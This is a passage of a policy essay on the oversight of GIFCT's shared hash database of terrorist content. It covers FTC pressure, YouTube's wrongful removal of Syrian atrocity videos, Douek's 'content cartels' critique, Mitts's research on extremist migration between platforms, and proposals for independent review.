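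In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into what it called censorship by technology platforms, and asked, among other things, whether companies' restrictions had resulted from anticompetitive conduct. In June it approved a merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and IPG on condition that they did not coordinate with others to withhold advertising from publishers over political views. In August its chairman warned large technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans to comply with foreign rules, including Britain's and the EU's.

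These actions matter to any company that uses GIFCT's database, although none of them targeted it. A British regulator could penalise an American platform for not matching uploads against a terrorist list, while the FTC could object if the same matching removed Americans' lawful posts. A company could respond by matching only uploads from British users. It could also leave the consortium, or keep its participation quiet, which would make the system even harder to supervise.

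So far, GIFCT's membership has grown despite this pressure. X left in 2025, but there is no evidence that the inquiries caused its departure. Stabile saw a separate danger in X's owner, Elon Musk, who was then also an adviser to the president and could influence moderation through both the government and a large platform. Stabile also feared that large companies with smaller safety teams would share fewer hashes, making the database less useful to everyone else.

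### Evidence of war crimes in Syria

The best-documented harm from removing supposed terrorist content comes less from deliberate decisions than from automated detection. In 2017 YouTube began to rely more heavily on machine learning to find extremist videos. That August the *New York Times* reported that YouTube had removed thousands of videos that could help document atrocities in Syria. Activists and monitoring groups had filmed or collected some of them for this purpose. YouTube restored some of the videos after complaints.

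Such videos can be important in court. In the same month, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based partly on videos of executions posted on social media. Investigators can use a video only if a copy survives, and a Syrian who filmed an attack may have died, fled or lost the phone.

In 2020, Human Rights Watch tried to measure the wider problem by checking posts, photographs and videos that its reports had cited as evidence of abuses. It found that about 11% were no longer online. This figure covers many countries and doesn't show how much was removed by software. It may also understate the loss, because the organisation could check only material that its researchers had found before it disappeared.

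Public accounts attribute the Syrian removals to YouTube's own system, and there is no good evidence that a shared list caused them. The case therefore shows harm from automated detection at one company. A shared list could extend that harm if a member hashed an execution video as graphic violence. Another platform could then block the same video when an activist tried to save it there. The match would be correct, and only the context would show that the activist was preserving evidence.

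Allison-Hope and colleagues considered whether GIFCT should help to preserve removed material. They concluded that it should mainly argue for a legal exemption that would let companies store possible evidence despite laws that require deletion. A narrow exemption might let a company keep removed videos in a locked archive, with access only for courts and approved investigators who request it. It would also let companies recheck old entries in the hash database. However, the archive could seriously harm privacy, because it would contain pictures of victims and of people whom an armed group might still want to find.

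### Content cartels and safe havens

Douek uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. She is partly concerned that these arrangements expand. Companies first shared hashes of child abuse images, on which almost everyone agrees, and then applied the model to terrorism, on which there is much less agreement. Politicians and researchers have since proposed similar systems for foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes and hate speech.

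Even the original model has produced errors. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation listed the cover of *Virgin Killer*, an album by the German band Scorpions. Douek treats the listing as a mistake. Because of this single entry, British internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in the country temporarily could not edit Wikipedia at all.

The argument about power applies even when platforms make no mistakes. A lawful speaker banned from one platform can usually move to another. When platforms coordinate, that may no longer be possible, and it is harder to find out who made the decision. In a review of the essay for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, James Grimmelmann adds that coordination could increase surveillance, because a platform may want to know what its users do elsewhere before it judges their posts. Lantern's exchange of account details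 is a step in that direction, though few would dispute its purpose.

Douek wants companies to cooperate through lasting, transparent and accountable institutions instead of improvised deals after each crisis. She accepts that influence campaigns and terrorist groups use many platforms at once (one suspected Russian operation in 2019 used more than 30), and that more competition won't solve every problem with online speech. She calls outside oversight essential for closer coordination to be credible, and notes that early proposals for coordination often include it but companies haven't put it into practice.

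Tamar Mitts provides evidence for the other side in *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025). According to Stabile's review, Mitts studied more than 100 hate groups and militant organisations, from the Proud Boys to Islamic State, and found that they move between platforms to reach a large audience without giving up the messages that would get them banned. People who moved to Gab, a site with looser rules, after Twitter suspended them became significantly more likely to post hateful content and engaged more with posts from the Oath Keepers, an American militia.

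This evidence suggests that the differences between platforms that protect free speech, by letting a wrongly banned activist start again elsewhere, also help extremist groups rebuild. But the Gab finding concerns people who chose to move there, so it doesn't show that suspensions made everyone who lost an account more extreme. Mitts also agrees with part of Douek's argument, warning that centralised moderation can give a small number of actors too much power over speech.

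A simple model shows why both concerns can be right. Suppose one person posts a propaganda clip on ten platforms and another posts a harmless picture on the same ten. Each platform on its own has a 60% chance of recognising the clip and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging the picture. Assume that the platforms judge independently and that members automatically remove anything on the shared list.

| | No shared list | One company can list an item | Two companies must agree |
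|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten remove the clip | 0.6% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| Chance that all ten remove the harmless picture | Practically zero | 9.6% | 0.43% |
| Average number of platforms that remove the harmless picture | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

The 9.6% in the middle column is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, the chance that at least one of the ten companies makes the mistake. Sharing almost closes the gap that extremists exploit, but it also multiplies wrongful removals nearly tenfold. Requiring two companies to agree before an item goes on the list keeps most of the benefit and prevents most of the extra harm.

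The rule would work less well in practice, because companies make some of the same mistakes and deal with some of the same governments. Two American platforms may both react to the same designation, so it would help if the second company came from another country. Waiting for a second company would also take time during an attack. GIFCT could let one company list footage provisionally during a declared incident and require a second to confirm it within a few days.

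Shared lists also can't close every gap that Mitts describes. Much of her evidence concerns written posts, which image hashes can't match, and a platform that welcomes extremists has little reason to join GIFCT. Stabile mentions an exception among platforms outside GIFCT, the messaging app TamTam. In late 2022 it removed more than a dozen channels linked to the white supremacist Terrorgram Collective, whose users had begun to arrive from Telegram. He suggests that researchers study such cases to learn how monitoring and public pressure can help.

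The case for a common list is strong for attack footage, because the recording identifies the event and platforms gain little by deciding separately. Differences between companies are more valuable when judging glorification, since a news archive and a children's game can reasonably reach opposite decisions about the same portrait of a dead commander. Members could share an entry for such an image to prompt review of matching posts, without expecting one another to remove them.

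### Who oversees the database

GIFCT has met Douek's demand for outside oversight less than the rest of her argument. BSR's 2021 assessment was the most thorough review of how GIFCT should work, and it made 47 recommendations, according to GIFCT's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021). GIFCT commissioned and paid for the assessment, but BSR kept control of the contents. BSR later trained GIFCT's members and helped review applicants, so it would be less independent if it assessed GIFCT again.

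BSR recommended that a person review content before a company adds its hash to the database, that outsiders check whether entries meet the criteria, and that researchers have access to the hashes and the content behind them. Researchers still have no access, and a company's label doesn't show whether a person reviewed the item. BSR also recommended that companies publish information about how they use the database. According to Stabile, only YouTube reports how many hashes it contributes.

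BSR considered a board of only the four founding companies unsustainable, and suggested that GIFCT review within two years whether outsiders should share in its decisions. The board has since added only other companies, which gives more influence to smaller platforms but none to users, researchers or human rights groups. GIFCT reports that members elected Discord and Twitch for 2026, and in November 2026 it was opening another elected seat.

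The Independent Advisory Committee includes those groups and writes an annual report on GIFCT's performance and priorities, but its role is only advisory, and the board can answer the report or ignore it. The board also reviews and updates the committee's membership, so the companies have a say in who assesses them. The committee's access to discussions is useful, but its members would also need access to the database entries and the content behind them to discover a politically motivated entry.

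GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council on November 18, 2026, describing the change as a move towards a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model" for working with outsiders. Flexibility could help if, for instance, the council called in people who know a region or language after an attack there, but the board could also use it to consult critics less often. The council's independence will depend on whether it can choose its own questions, publish disagreements without the board's consent and examine a sample of entries that the companies haven't selected.

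Such a body could use the safeguards that participants proposed to the Global Network Initiative in a discussion, though these were not formal recommendations. They included human review of high-risk signals, limits on bulk downloads, and independent oversight that involves affected communities. Limits on downloads would make it harder for an official or employee to copy the whole list and use it for surveillance.

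Participants also suggested that systems automatically flag unusual behaviour. This could help to detect political capture without making the list public. If a company normally adds 100 hashes a month under the glorification label but adds 2,000 in the month after a government bans a party, an alert could lead an outside reviewer to examine a random sample of the new entries. The increase might have an innocent explanation, such as a real wave of propaganda, so the reviewer would need to see the content before the company deleted it.
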